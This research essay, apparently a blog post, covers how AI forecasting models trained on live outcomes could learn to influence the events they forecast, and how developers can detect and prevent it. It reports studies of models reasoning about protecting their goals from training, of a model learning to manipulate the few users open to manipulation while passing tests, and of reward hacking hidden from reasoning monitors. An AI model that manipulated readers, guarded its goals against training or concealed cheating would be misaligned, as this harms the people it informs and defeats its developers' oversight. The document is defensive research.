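Models that reason about their own training were hypothetical when Wei Dai wrote the post, but they now exist. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report an example they noticed while reading transcripts from standard tests at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. GLM-5.3 occasionally considered, unprompted, that its output might be used for training and that a bad action now could become more likely later. It sometimes took this into account when deciding what to do. The test environments mentioned neither training nor future models.

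In Højmark and Newman's examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. They warn that the same reasoning could preserve goals the developers don't want, since a model could behave well during training and then stop. They guess that the habit grew out of reinforcement learning, as an extension of elaborate reasoning about tests and rewards. OpenAI has observed such elaborate reasoning by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. In some scenarios it was so tangled that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training. A forum post, *training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, likewise reports that models sometimes adjust their behaviour based on how it will affect later checkpoints, and in some cases describe those checkpoints as future versions of themselves.

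According to the section headings of Mowshowitz's (2026) review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes a "Goal-Guarding Evaluation". Goal-guarding is behaviour that protects a model's goals from training.

None of the reported cases involved forecasting or showed a model trying to change an outcome in the world. They do weaken the assumption that a model has no notion of anything beyond the current question. They also somewhat support the pessimistic side of the discussion under Wei Dai's post, if Højmark and Newman are right that reinforcement learning within single episodes led to reasoning about what comes after them. That is their best guess from reading transcripts, and the behaviour might instead have come from text about AI training in the model's original data.

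The choice of base model therefore matters more than it seemed to. *AlphaBet* started from GLM-4.5-Air, an older member of the GLM family. Nothing suggests that the older model reasons this way, but a developer who repeated the experiment with a newer one might get a model that does. Sealing and backtesting wouldn't remove this reasoning. A model that understands how sealed training works could correctly conclude that accurate sealed forecasts are the surest way to be released unchanged.

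### The argument that dangerous predictors are rare

Bengio and colleagues argue that a model is unlikely to arrive at a harmful goal by chance. A model that reliably brings about an unlikely and complicated outcome must have been guided toward it, and training that ignores the consequences of the model's answers gives no such guidance.

The argument has three steps. First, the harms they consider take coordination. Their design puts a guardrail around the predictor, which asks it how likely each answer is to cause harm and blocks the risky ones. To get a harmful plan past the guardrail, the predictor would have to underestimate harm on many separate questions and keep its story straight throughout. Second, among all the predictors with a given training loss, very few would do this. Third, training that never looks at consequences has no particular reason to favour those few. They combine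 the last two steps into a bound:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss, before training has favoured any of them. C is the most that training could multiply that share by accident. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured R or C for a real model.

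The bound is a theorem, but its usefulness depends on four conditions. Training must not concentrate heavily on dangerous predictors by accident. Dangerous predictors must be rare at every level of loss, including those that training passes through on the way to a good model. Training must be consequence-invariant, in the sense described earlier. The dataset and starting assumptions must be neutral, meaning that nobody has arranged them to steer the result.

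A sealed forecasting pipeline can meet the third condition, but the others are harder to meet. Bengio and colleagues say it would be very surprising if a randomly initialised predictor could achieve a complex, dangerous goal, and that seems right. But forecasting models start from language models that have learned to imitate people, including their goals, and have often been through reinforcement learning on other tasks. Dangerous tendencies may be much more common in these models than in randomly initialised ones. Bengio and colleagues' design deliberately avoids both kinds of training, so it would be a mistake to apply their conclusion to a pipeline that includes them.

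The argument also depends on errors being independent. If a plan needs 20 false reassurances, and a model gives each with an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 20 is 1 in 10⁴⁰. If a single habit causes all of them, such as a general tendency to play down risks that involve the model's own forecasts, the chance is 1%. Training could produce a habit that simple. C is supposed to account for this possibility, but no one knows how large C must therefore be.

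Much of the influence discussed here is outside the argument's scope. Bengio and colleagues restrict it to harms that are unlikely to result from a single mistaken prediction. In the bank example, where 10% and 90% are both stable answers, publishing 90% once could start a run, and a model could arrive at that number by chance or through ordinary retraining. Their guarantee also covers only one predictor at a time, and they leave systems of interacting predictors to future work. Five honest forecasters would therefore each satisfy the guarantee even if they settled on 90% together.

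## Testing a pipeline for remaining influence

A forecast that helped cause its outcome gets the same score as one that only predicted it, so a developer can't detect remaining influence from scores alone. Good calibration doesn't rule it out either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasts which shape outcomes can be perfectly calibrated and still explain none of the variation between events. In the earlier example with a = 0.1 and b = 0.8, a model that publishes 50% on every question makes every event 50% likely. Half of them then happen, so the model looks perfectly calibrated.

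Three other tests are more useful. A developer can compare published forecasts with randomly withheld ones, train the model in a simulated world where influencing events increases its reward, and inspect the pipeline's records.

### Comparing released and withheld forecasts

A pipeline that withholds forecasts at random already collects the data needed to test for remaining influence. The test compares outcomes on questions whose forecasts were published with outcomes on questions whose forecasts were withheld. Since the two groups differ only by chance, publication must have caused any difference in outcomes too large to be luck.

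Old records of published forecasts can't replace the random draw. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of a lender that charges higher interest to people it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. The lender's records would show that its predictions were accurate, but not how many of those people would have repaid a loan at a lower rate.

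Comparing how often events happen in each group can miss the influence entirely. Suppose readers expect even odds on every question, and half the forecasts are 80% and half are 20%. If publication makes the events forecast at 80% two percentage points more likely and those forecast at 20% two points less likely, the shifts cancel and the average event rate doesn't change.

| Forecast | Yes if withheld | Yes if released | Went the forecast's way if withheld | Went the forecast's way if released |
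|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 82% | 80% | 82% |
| 20% | 20% | 18% | 80% | 82% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 80% | 82% |

The overall share of Yes answers is 50% in both groups because the increases and decreases cancel out. The effect appears only when the analysis accounts for the direction of each forecast.

That direction depends on what readers believed beforehand. A 30% forecast of a bank run is below one half, but it would alarm depositors who had expected 5%. The developer should therefore record a reference for each question before the draw, such as a market price or a historical rate. A Yes counts as going the forecast's way if the forecast is above the reference, and a No does if it is below.

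The test should look for outcomes moving either toward or away from the forecast. A warning that people act on pushes the outcome away, and training can reinforce that kind of influence too. Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts could still cancel out, so it helps to analyse subjects separately, as long as the developer chooses the subjects before seeing the results.

The number of questions needed in each group is roughly

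n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p)/d²,

where p is the share of events that go the forecast's way and d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For two points near 50%, n is about 9,800. If the developer releases nine forecasts for each one withheld, the 2 in the formula becomes 1 + 1/9, and the test needs about 5,400 withheld questions and nine times as many released ones.

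Han and colleagues' FutureWorld would yield about 32 scorable withheld questions a day at a 10% draw.

| Average effect of publication | Withheld questions needed | Days at 32 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 220 | 7 |
| 5 points | 870 | 27 |
| 2 points | 5,400 | 170 |
| 1 point | 21,800 | 680 |

Withholding half the forecasts would cut the 170 days to 61, but users would lose half their forecasts in the meantime. Subtracting each forecast from its outcome before comparing the groups would also shorten the test, without withholding more forecasts, because it removes the variation that the forecast already explains. At the Brier score of 0.190 that Turtel and colleagues reached in 2025, the test would take about 130 days. If related questions share draws in groups of five, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.25, the test takes twice as long.

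An average effect of two points could also come from an effect of 40 points on 5% of the questions. If the screening checklist has already flagged those questions, the developer can test them separately. By the same formula, that test needs only about 14 withheld questions, or nine days' worth, though the formula is unreliable for such small numbers. The full test is still necessary to detect influence that the checklist missed.

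After 170 days, a measured difference of zero would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points. That result would be reassuring if influence is spread evenly across questions, but it would also be consistent with a 28-point effect on one question in twenty.

An older method tests for influence without withholding anything. In *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013) proposed adding a little random noise to each prediction a live system makes, then checking whether the noise reappears in its later predictions. The noise is unrelated to anything else, so if it reappears, the system is affecting its own inputs. They chose noise because their classifier was part of a search engine, where it may be unclear what should happen if a model is switched off. Their pilot recovered the shape of the feedback fairly well, but it used old log data to which they had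 added the feedback themselves, not a live system.

A forecasting developer could randomly shift each published forecast up or down by five points and check whether outcomes shift in the same direction. With b = 0.2 and the same Brier score of 0.190, this would take about 15,000 questions, or 46 days if FutureWorld published all its forecasts. Users would get numbers the developer knows to be slightly wrong, and they should at least be told so. The method also misses any effect of publication that doesn't depend on the number, such as drawing attention to a question.

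Neither method detects influence that occurs before the draw, because the model's searches and the public wording of the question affect released and withheld questions alike. If staff leak withheld forecasts, the two groups become more similar and the test understates the effect. A positive result shows only that readers respond to the forecasts. Whether training rewards the model for that response depends on which outcomes the developer scores.

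### Training in a world with a known influence route

A developer can test whether training would teach a model to exploit its readers. The developer builds a simulation in which forecasts change outcomes by a known amount, then trains the model there with and without each safeguard. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on a language model that forecasts events.

The closest experiment is probably the one in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, then decides and continues the conversation. Users who try it have a good experience and give better ratings, so the model learned to talk them into it, for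 example by leaving out the drawbacks. The researchers call this setting unrealistic, and the model was rewarded for ratings instead of accuracy, but it increased its reward by influencing what a user did, as a forecasting model could with its readers.

In another of their settings, only 2% of users were open to manipulation. The model learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. It often passed standard tests for flattery and toxic language, and mixing in safety training improved its test results but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. A forecasting experiment that reported only average scores could easily miss a model that exaggerates on one question in fifty.

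Two experiments from 2026 bear on whether a model rewarded for correct predictions will change the thing it predicts. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model when its description of its own behaviour matched what it did. When training could change only the descriptions, they became more accurate, and another model using them predicted refusals correctly 92% of the time, up from 36%. When training could change the behaviour, the model's failure rate on a benchmark of harmful requests fell from 15.0% to 0.5%, because it began to do what it had said it would. The researchers intended this change, but a forecaster should not make events match its predictions.

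*ANTE* (Ge, Ruan et al., 2026) trained coding agents to predict the result of each action before taking it, and the share of correct predictions rose from 44% to 69%. The reward for trusting a correct prediction also affected which actions the agents learned to take, so some of the rise could have come from choosing actions with predictable results. Having the model predict the results of the same fixed list of actions before and after training would separate this effect from better foresight.

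The missing experiment could use a few thousand invented banks, each with a news file. The news helps predict a run at some banks and is useless for the others, which have a 50% chance of a run if nobody reads a forecast. Simulated depositors read the forecasts for half of the banks in each group and respond with a = 0.1 and b = 0.8. The table shows the answers that the earlier algebra predicts for banks with useless news and depositors who read the forecasts.

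| Training condition | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Each forecast published and scored, with a baseline that ignores the outcome | 0 or 1 |
| Group's mean published, GRPO without division by the spread | 0.5 |
| All forecasts sealed | 0.5 |
| 10% of questions withheld at random and only those scored | 0.5 |
| Sealed training, releases chosen by live score | Drifts towards 0 or 1 if some checkpoints exaggerate |
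| Sealed training, releases chosen on resolved questions | 0.5 in the long run |

The first condition matters most, because if the model doesn't learn to exaggerate there, it may just be too weak to do so, and good behaviour in the other conditions proves nothing. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, selection increased the shift in users only among models with more than 60% accuracy.

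The banks with useless news matter too, because a model can improve its score on them only through influence. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. A further condition could let the model edit the page that records whether a bank failed. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses a similar setup for coding, where the model can alter the environment that scores it but nobody suggests that it should.

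Each condition needs repeated runs because results can vary widely between them. One of Krueger and colleagues' learning algorithms kept choosing the unwanted action 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five, and passed in the other two. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports that the point at which coding models started mostly cheating also varied substantially between runs, and that the initial rate of cheating didn't determine it. If a safeguard fails in one run out of five, a single run has an 80% chance of looking clean. With 14 runs, the chance that they all look clean falls below 5%. Testing six conditions this way would take 84 runs, so the first experiments would probably have to use small models.

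A developer could also use the same world to find out which reporting habit a model has learned from sealed training. The developer would tell the model that depositors will read its next answer, then see whether it gives 0.5, 0.625 or 0.667 in the earlier example with a = 0.5 and b = 0.2. Distinguishing an honest 0.625 from an exaggerated 0.667 would take many questions.

A failure in the simulation is good evidence that a safeguard doesn't work as designed, but a pass is weaker evidence that it does, because real readers behave less regularly than simulated ones and the model may recognise that the world is artificial. If a checkpoint learned to exaggerate, the developer should also keep it well away from the release process.

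### Inspecting the records

An audit of records can find routes of influence that the other tests miss, including routes through searches and staff. FutureWorld's stored rollouts and daily checkpoints already contain much of what an auditor would need.

The auditor can begin by checking the tool calls for requests that sent text to a website, contained a forecast, or went to the page that would settle the question. Any such request is worth reading in full, because counts alone are ambiguous. Afifi and colleagues' model searched much less after training while its accuracy improved, so a large change in how often a model searches may be harmless.

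The auditor should next check the access logs to confirm that only the pipeline's own software opened sealed rollouts before the pipeline recorded the answer. If people opened any before then, the auditor should check whether those forecasts were more extreme than the rest, because that pattern can reward false alarms.

For each release, the auditor needs a list of the candidate checkpoints, the data used to compare them, and the date of every outcome in that data. Bengio and colleagues' standard rules out any outcome that a candidate's published forecasts could have affected. The auditor should then repeat the comparison using the stated data and rule. If the result is a different checkpoint from the one the team released, something else influenced the choice, perhaps a live leaderboard that everyone had seen.

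Reading the model's reasoning can reveal some cheating, but not all of it. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of the episodes in which models cheated. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes cases in which the submitted code contained a cheat that the reasoning omitted or presented as legitimate. Williams and colleagues found that training had distorted their models' reasoning towards justifying whatever earned rewards.

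Suppose the model tries to influence an event in two of FutureWorld's 2,000 daily rollouts, 72% of such rollouts contain an explicit mention of the attempt, and a reviewer reads 100 rollouts at random each day. The reviewer then has about a 7% chance of finding an attempt on any given day and an 89% chance of finding at least one over a month. The 72% figure comes from tasks with tools, not forecasting, so the real chance could be much lower. The reviewer's findings should not affect the reward, because Deng and colleagues warn that interventions during training can teach models to hide their cheating.

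### Warning signs and innocent explanations

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts grow more extreme, but only on influenceable questions | The model has become better at politics and business | Ask about resolved events in the same subjects. Real skill improves those scores too |
| Released forecasts are more accurate than withheld ones | Luck, or easier questions among those exempt from withholding | Compare only questions that entered the draw, over a longer period |
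| Live scores improve while scores on resolved questions get worse | The saved news is poor, or the live questions have become easier | Give old and new checkpoints the same sealed live questions |
| More searches reach the resolution source | It is the best place to find past results | Check whether the source counts or responds to visits |
| Staff mostly open extreme forecasts | They are looking for malfunctions | Give them random samples and see whether the habit continues |

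The third sign has some experimental support. Hudson's toy models showed a similar split in accuracy when they learned to steer a decision maker, and pretraining them on historical data made no major difference.

Higher accuracy on released forecasts doesn't by itself show that a model was rewarded for influence, because an honest model can produce it. In the example where publication moves events from 80% to 82%, a forecast of 80% has an expected Brier score of 0.160 when withheld and 0.148 when released. Readers made the events more predictable, but the model didn't exaggerate and no update rewarded it. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment with 26 companies, influence made the released forecasts less accurate, so a developer should investigate a gap in either direction.

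A month of FutureWorld's data would barely be enough to tell whether such a gap was real. With about 960 withheld forecasts and a standard deviation of 0.2 per score, chance alone could produce a difference of 0.013.

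## Combining the safeguards and counting their cost

No single safeguard blocks every way a forecast can influence its outcome, and some have far greater drawbacks than others. The table is based on the assumptions that 5% of questions are influenceable, that the screen correctly classifies 90% of influenceable questions and 90% of the rest, and that the random draw withholds 10% of forecasts. The other figures come from the schedules and experiments described earlier.

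| Safeguard | Route closed | Route left open | Training data lost | Delay added | Loss to users | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtesting | Forecast or research changing the event | Choosing releases by live score; habits that appear after release | None, but each new base model shrinks the supply | None; rewards come at once | None directly | Follows from the order of events; experiments show accuracy gains |
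| Sealing | Readers acting on training forecasts | Staff leaks, search traces, other people's forecasts | None | None | Every forecast from the sealed model | Argument |
| Embargo | Same as sealing, until the question resolves | Same as sealing, plus effects on later events | None | None for training | Forecasts come too late to use | Argument |
| Screening | Rewards for influence on the questions removed | Questions the screen misses | 14% | None | Possibly weaker forecasts on politics and business | No published test |
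| Separate published checkpoint | Rewards for published forecasts | Choosing releases by live score; copies that answer alike | None | None for training | A model up to 43 days old | Argument, plus selection experiments on tiny models |
| Archived research tools | Traces left by searches | The final answer | Unknown for daily copies; 25% of events in one backtest | About an hour | None if the published model keeps live search | Experiments on accuracy, none on influence |
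| Random withholding | Rewards for forecasts that people read | Other forecasters, search traces | 90% | Ten times as long to collect the same data | 10% of forecasts | A derivation and one toy experiment |

### Which safeguards overlap

Backtesting makes an embargo unnecessary in training, because the event is over before the model answers. It doesn't control how the developer picks the next release, so the developer also needs a rule to compare checkpoints only on resolved questions. A separate published checkpoint needs the same rule.

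Sealing and an embargo both withhold forecasts, but for different lengths of time, so a forecast needs only one of them. Sealing also makes most screening redundant, because removing 14% of the questions loses data and protects very little if nobody reads the forecasts. Screening is still needed for a published question whose wording alone could change the outcome, as in the Coinbase case.

Sealing and archived tools complement each other because sealing hides the model's forecast and the archive hides the research behind it. In a backtest, the archive instead keeps the model from seeing the outcome.

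### A data budget

Han and colleagues' FutureWorld asks 500 questions a day and gets usable answers to about 322. Suppose a developer screens those questions, withholds a random share of the forecasts on the questions that pass, and trains only on the withheld forecasts. The table shows how many questions a day would remain for training. The screens' error rates, the 5% share of influenceable questions and the shares withheld are assumptions.

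| Screen | Left after screening | 5% withheld | 10% withheld | 25% withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 70%, wrongly removes 3% | 302 | 15 | 30 | 75 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly removes 10% | 277 | 14 | 28 | 69 |
| Catches 98%, wrongly removes 30% | 214 | 11 | 21 | 54 |

With the middle screen and a 10% draw, collecting 10,000 questions would take almost exactly a year.

Much of that loss is unnecessary, because a withheld forecast has no readers and so doesn't need screening. The screen can instead be used to decide which forecasts to withhold. The developer publishes and trains on every forecast that passes, and makes the 10% draw only for questions the screen flags.

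| Screen | Training questions per day | Days to reach 10,000 | Influenceable questions missed per day | Forecasts users lose per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 70%, wrongly removes 3% | 304 | 33 | 4.8 | 3 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly removes 10% | 281 | 36 | 1.6 | 7 |
| Catches 98%, wrongly removes 30% | 225 | 44 | 0.3 | 17 |

The middle screen makes this ten times faster, but about 57 of the 10,000 questions would be influenceable and have forecasts that people had read. If 30% of FutureWorld's questions were influenceable instead of 5%, the same screen would miss about ten influenceable questions a day.

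Publishing forecasts from a separate checkpoint provides more training data than either arrangement. The copy in training makes sealed forecasts on all 322 questions and accumulates 10,000 forecasts in 31 days. The developer pays for extra computing, and users get a slightly older model. Random withholding is therefore a poor way to collect training data, but it is still the best way to measure influence. A developer with two copies can withhold 10% of the public copy's forecasts for measurement and still train on sealed forecasts for every question.

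The budget also counts all questions as equally useful, which they aren't. Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) reports that about 848,000 numerical questions resolved on Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi in 2026, or about 304,000 without duplicates. Mantic dropped sports, weather and cryptocurrency prices as off-topic, which left about 6,600. It then cut these to about 3,900 by removing low-quality questions, such as what someone will say or how many views a video will get. An influence screen would also remove many of those low-quality questions, but it would keep the weather questions. So a company that trained on published live forecasts and applied Mantic's standards would lose many of the questions safest from influence as well as the riskiest ones. If 30% of the 3,900 were influenceable, the middle screen would leave about 2,600.

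Mantic made up for its shortage of questions by generating 45,000 from news. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests using public databases of economic, health and weather statistics, which could supply hundreds of thousands of questions. A forecast could barely influence most official statistics. But many economic series rise and fall together, so a thousand questions about them may teach a model much less than a thousand unrelated ones.

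### How much protection is proportionate

The first argument for doing little is that the influence is probably rare and weak. In the earlier example with a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the gain from exaggerating took about 24,000 questions to match the noise in the scores. If only 5% of FutureWorld's scorable questions were like that, collecting 24,000 of them would take four years.

Most current training is also backtested. When Han and colleagues published FutureWorld, they knew of no earlier system that let a model do its own research on open questions and then trained it on the outcomes. Mantic still trains its newest agent, from November 2026, on past events, using research tools that hide everything published after the forecast date. Lightning Rod's *how we built the number 1 ai forecaster* describes updates that compare several rollouts on the same question, which cancels most of the gain from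 influence that the rollouts share. Safeguards that slow training also have a downside, because people make bad decisions based on inaccurate forecasts too.

The case for strictness is that a few questions could matter more than all the others. In the example with a = 0.1 and b = 0.8, four questions were enough for the gain to match the noise. At the assumed 5%, FutureWorld would produce about 16 influenceable questions a day, so if influence on all of them were that strong, one day would be more than enough. The disagreement depends largely on how influence is distributed across real questions, which nobody has measured.

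Readership is growing too. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* expected AI forecasts to gain influence as they approached the accuracy of superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The best specialised systems have since caught up, scoring 68.8 on the ForecastBench index against the typical superforecaster's 68.9, according to Harford (2026) in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* The comparison is rough, because the humans answered their questions in 2024. Forecasts can also reach many people without being published. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that many people can privately consult the same AI forecaster. If ten thousand depositors each ask a chatbot about their bank and get the same answer, the effect could be as large as that of a front-page story.

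Backtesting may also become harder to rely on. Mantic's base model, Inkling 2 Small, has a knowledge cutoff of 15 September 2026, and Mantic published its results on 24 November. That left ten weeks of events that the model couldn't know about. Developers who want to train on newer or longer-range events will be tempted to use open questions, and their agents will have more tools than the search box FutureWorld gives its agents.

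Companies have said little publicly about how they handle this. The clearest rule comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and covers human forecasts. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell question writers to avoid harmful self-fulfilling or self-negating effects, where the combined forecast could influence the event. Metaculus weighs benefits against risks and won't launch questions that pose a significant risk. Its moderator checklist also discourages questions about whether someone will say particular words, on the grounds that speakers under pressure choose vague words, which makes the result hard to judge. Metaculus and Mantic thus both remove some questions whose outcomes could be influenced, but for reasons unrelated to influence. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* recommends further research and gives the example of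 an AI recession forecast that frightens investors.

The large laboratories' practice is harder to establish. Dan Schwarz, chief executive of the forecasting company FutureSearch, guessed in The Transcript Desk's interview *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that these laboratories now give forecasting a lot of attention. He has signed nondisclosure agreements with several of them and wouldn't compare their approaches.

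The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because some safeguards have much larger drawbacks than others. Sealing training forecasts, logging access and choosing releases based on resolved questions lose almost no data, so they are worth doing even if influence is rare. Screening and random withholding have larger drawbacks, so a developer should add them only as the forecasts gain more readers or the readers gain more power over the outcomes.

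### A research group that publishes nothing

A group that only writes papers should start with backtesting, using news saved at the time, and use a separate set of resolved events to choose its checkpoints. It then doesn't need screening, embargoes or random withholding.

If resolved events run out, the group can add open questions with sealed forecasts. At FutureWorld's rate, this would supply 10,000 questions in a month. The earlier rules on access logs and staff reading would apply to these questions. If data is still short, the group should relax the archive restriction, because Ye and colleagues found that an archive covers some events too thinly to train on. For open questions, live search through a proxy would make some of those events usable, as long as the resolution source doesn't count visits or searches.

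This protection would not be enough if the group found in the access log that someone had traded on a sealed forecast or passed it on. It would also not be enough if the group decided to release the model after all, perhaps as a demonstration on its website. Before releasing it, the group should run the test with simulated readers described earlier.

### A company with a few clients

A forecast with few readers can still have a lot of influence. One of those readers might be the company whose merger the forecast is about, or a fund large enough to move the price. The forecasting company may also use the forecast itself. Schwarz says that FutureSearch trades about once a week on Polymarket and Kalshi, favouring high-volume geopolitical markets.

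The company should first give clients a frozen checkpoint and train a separate copy on resolved questions and sealed forecasts. It should then keep a register of the matters that each client, or the company's own trading desk, could affect, and leave questions about them out of live training. The register is needed because the two copies often give similar answers, a problem that sealing the forecasts does not solve.

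Random withholding suits this company badly. Suppose its clients ask 100 questions a day and 64 of them are scorable. If the company withheld forecasts for a random 10% of those, it would withhold about six a day, and detecting a two-point effect would take more than two years. Clients would also be paying for forecasts they didn't get.

Conditional forecasts are a better fit, because clients usually want to know what will happen if they act. Alexander reports that FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic all offer them. Mantic's post shows 100,000 forecasts of revenue and earnings for S&P 500 companies, made with and without each of 50 scenarios happening. Half of these forecasts can never be scored, because each scenario either happens or doesn't. Their quality is also uncertain. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional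 questions than on ordinary ones, and experts told Alexander that AI systems still trail the best superforecasters.

If data runs short, the company can drop the register first and bring those questions back with the client's forecast included as evidence. It should be much more reluctant to train on the forecasts that clients received. If it does so anyway, Mantic's reward offers some protection. To reduce noise, Mantic combines the score from the real outcome with the forecast's expected score if a reference forecast, made by several frontier models, were correct. The reference part doesn't depend on what happens, so influencing the event can't improve it.

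A calculation with the Brier score shows how much this could help. In the example with a = 0.1 and b = 0.8, suppose the reference forecast is 0.5 and the outcome and reference parts of the score have equal weight. Forecasting 1 has an expected penalty of 0.10 on the outcome and 0.50 on the reference, an average of 0.30. The honest forecast of 0.5 has an expected penalty of 0.25 on both, so it now scores better. It remains the best forecast as long as the outcome's weight is below 62.5%. However, the model also learns the reference's mistakes, including any exaggeration.

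If market prices regularly move towards a forecast in the hours after clients receive it, and do so more than after comparable sealed forecasts, the company may have misjudged its clients and should treat its forecasts as public.

### A public service with many readers

A public service should also start with two copies, but it needs the tighter rules in the release schedule described earlier. That schedule should be in place before the first public forecast, because a tendency to exaggerate is hard to detect once a model has learned it.

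Next, the service should randomly withhold about 10% of the forecasts it would otherwise publish, mainly to measure influence. At FutureWorld's volume, the service could then detect an average effect of two points in about 170 days. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which the withholding happens only inside the system's planning model, so users would lose no forecasts. But the service would then have no real outcomes for unread forecasts to compare with those for published ones, and it needs that comparison more than the extra 50 forecasts a day.

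Here the screen instead flags questions for which the service needs a written rule on what to publish, such as a labeled counterfactual forecast or one forecast for each possible response. For a few questions, such as whether a named bank will fail this week, the best rule may be the one Metaculus uses, which is not to publish the question.

The sealed copy can train on flagged questions too, so the screen need not reduce the training data. If the service has left these questions out as an extra precaution, it should restore them before weakening the seal or starting to train on published forecasts. If users object to missing forecasts, the service can cut the draw to 5%, although the test would then take about twice as long.

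A gap between released and withheld questions would show that readers respond to the forecasts, but not that training rewards the response. If the response is harmful, the service should change its publication rule for those questions. The warning signs listed earlier, such as forecasts that grow more extreme only on flagged questions, would give the service more reason to doubt the training. It should then stop releasing new checkpoints, return to the last one from before the drift, and check whether live scores have influenced any choices since then.
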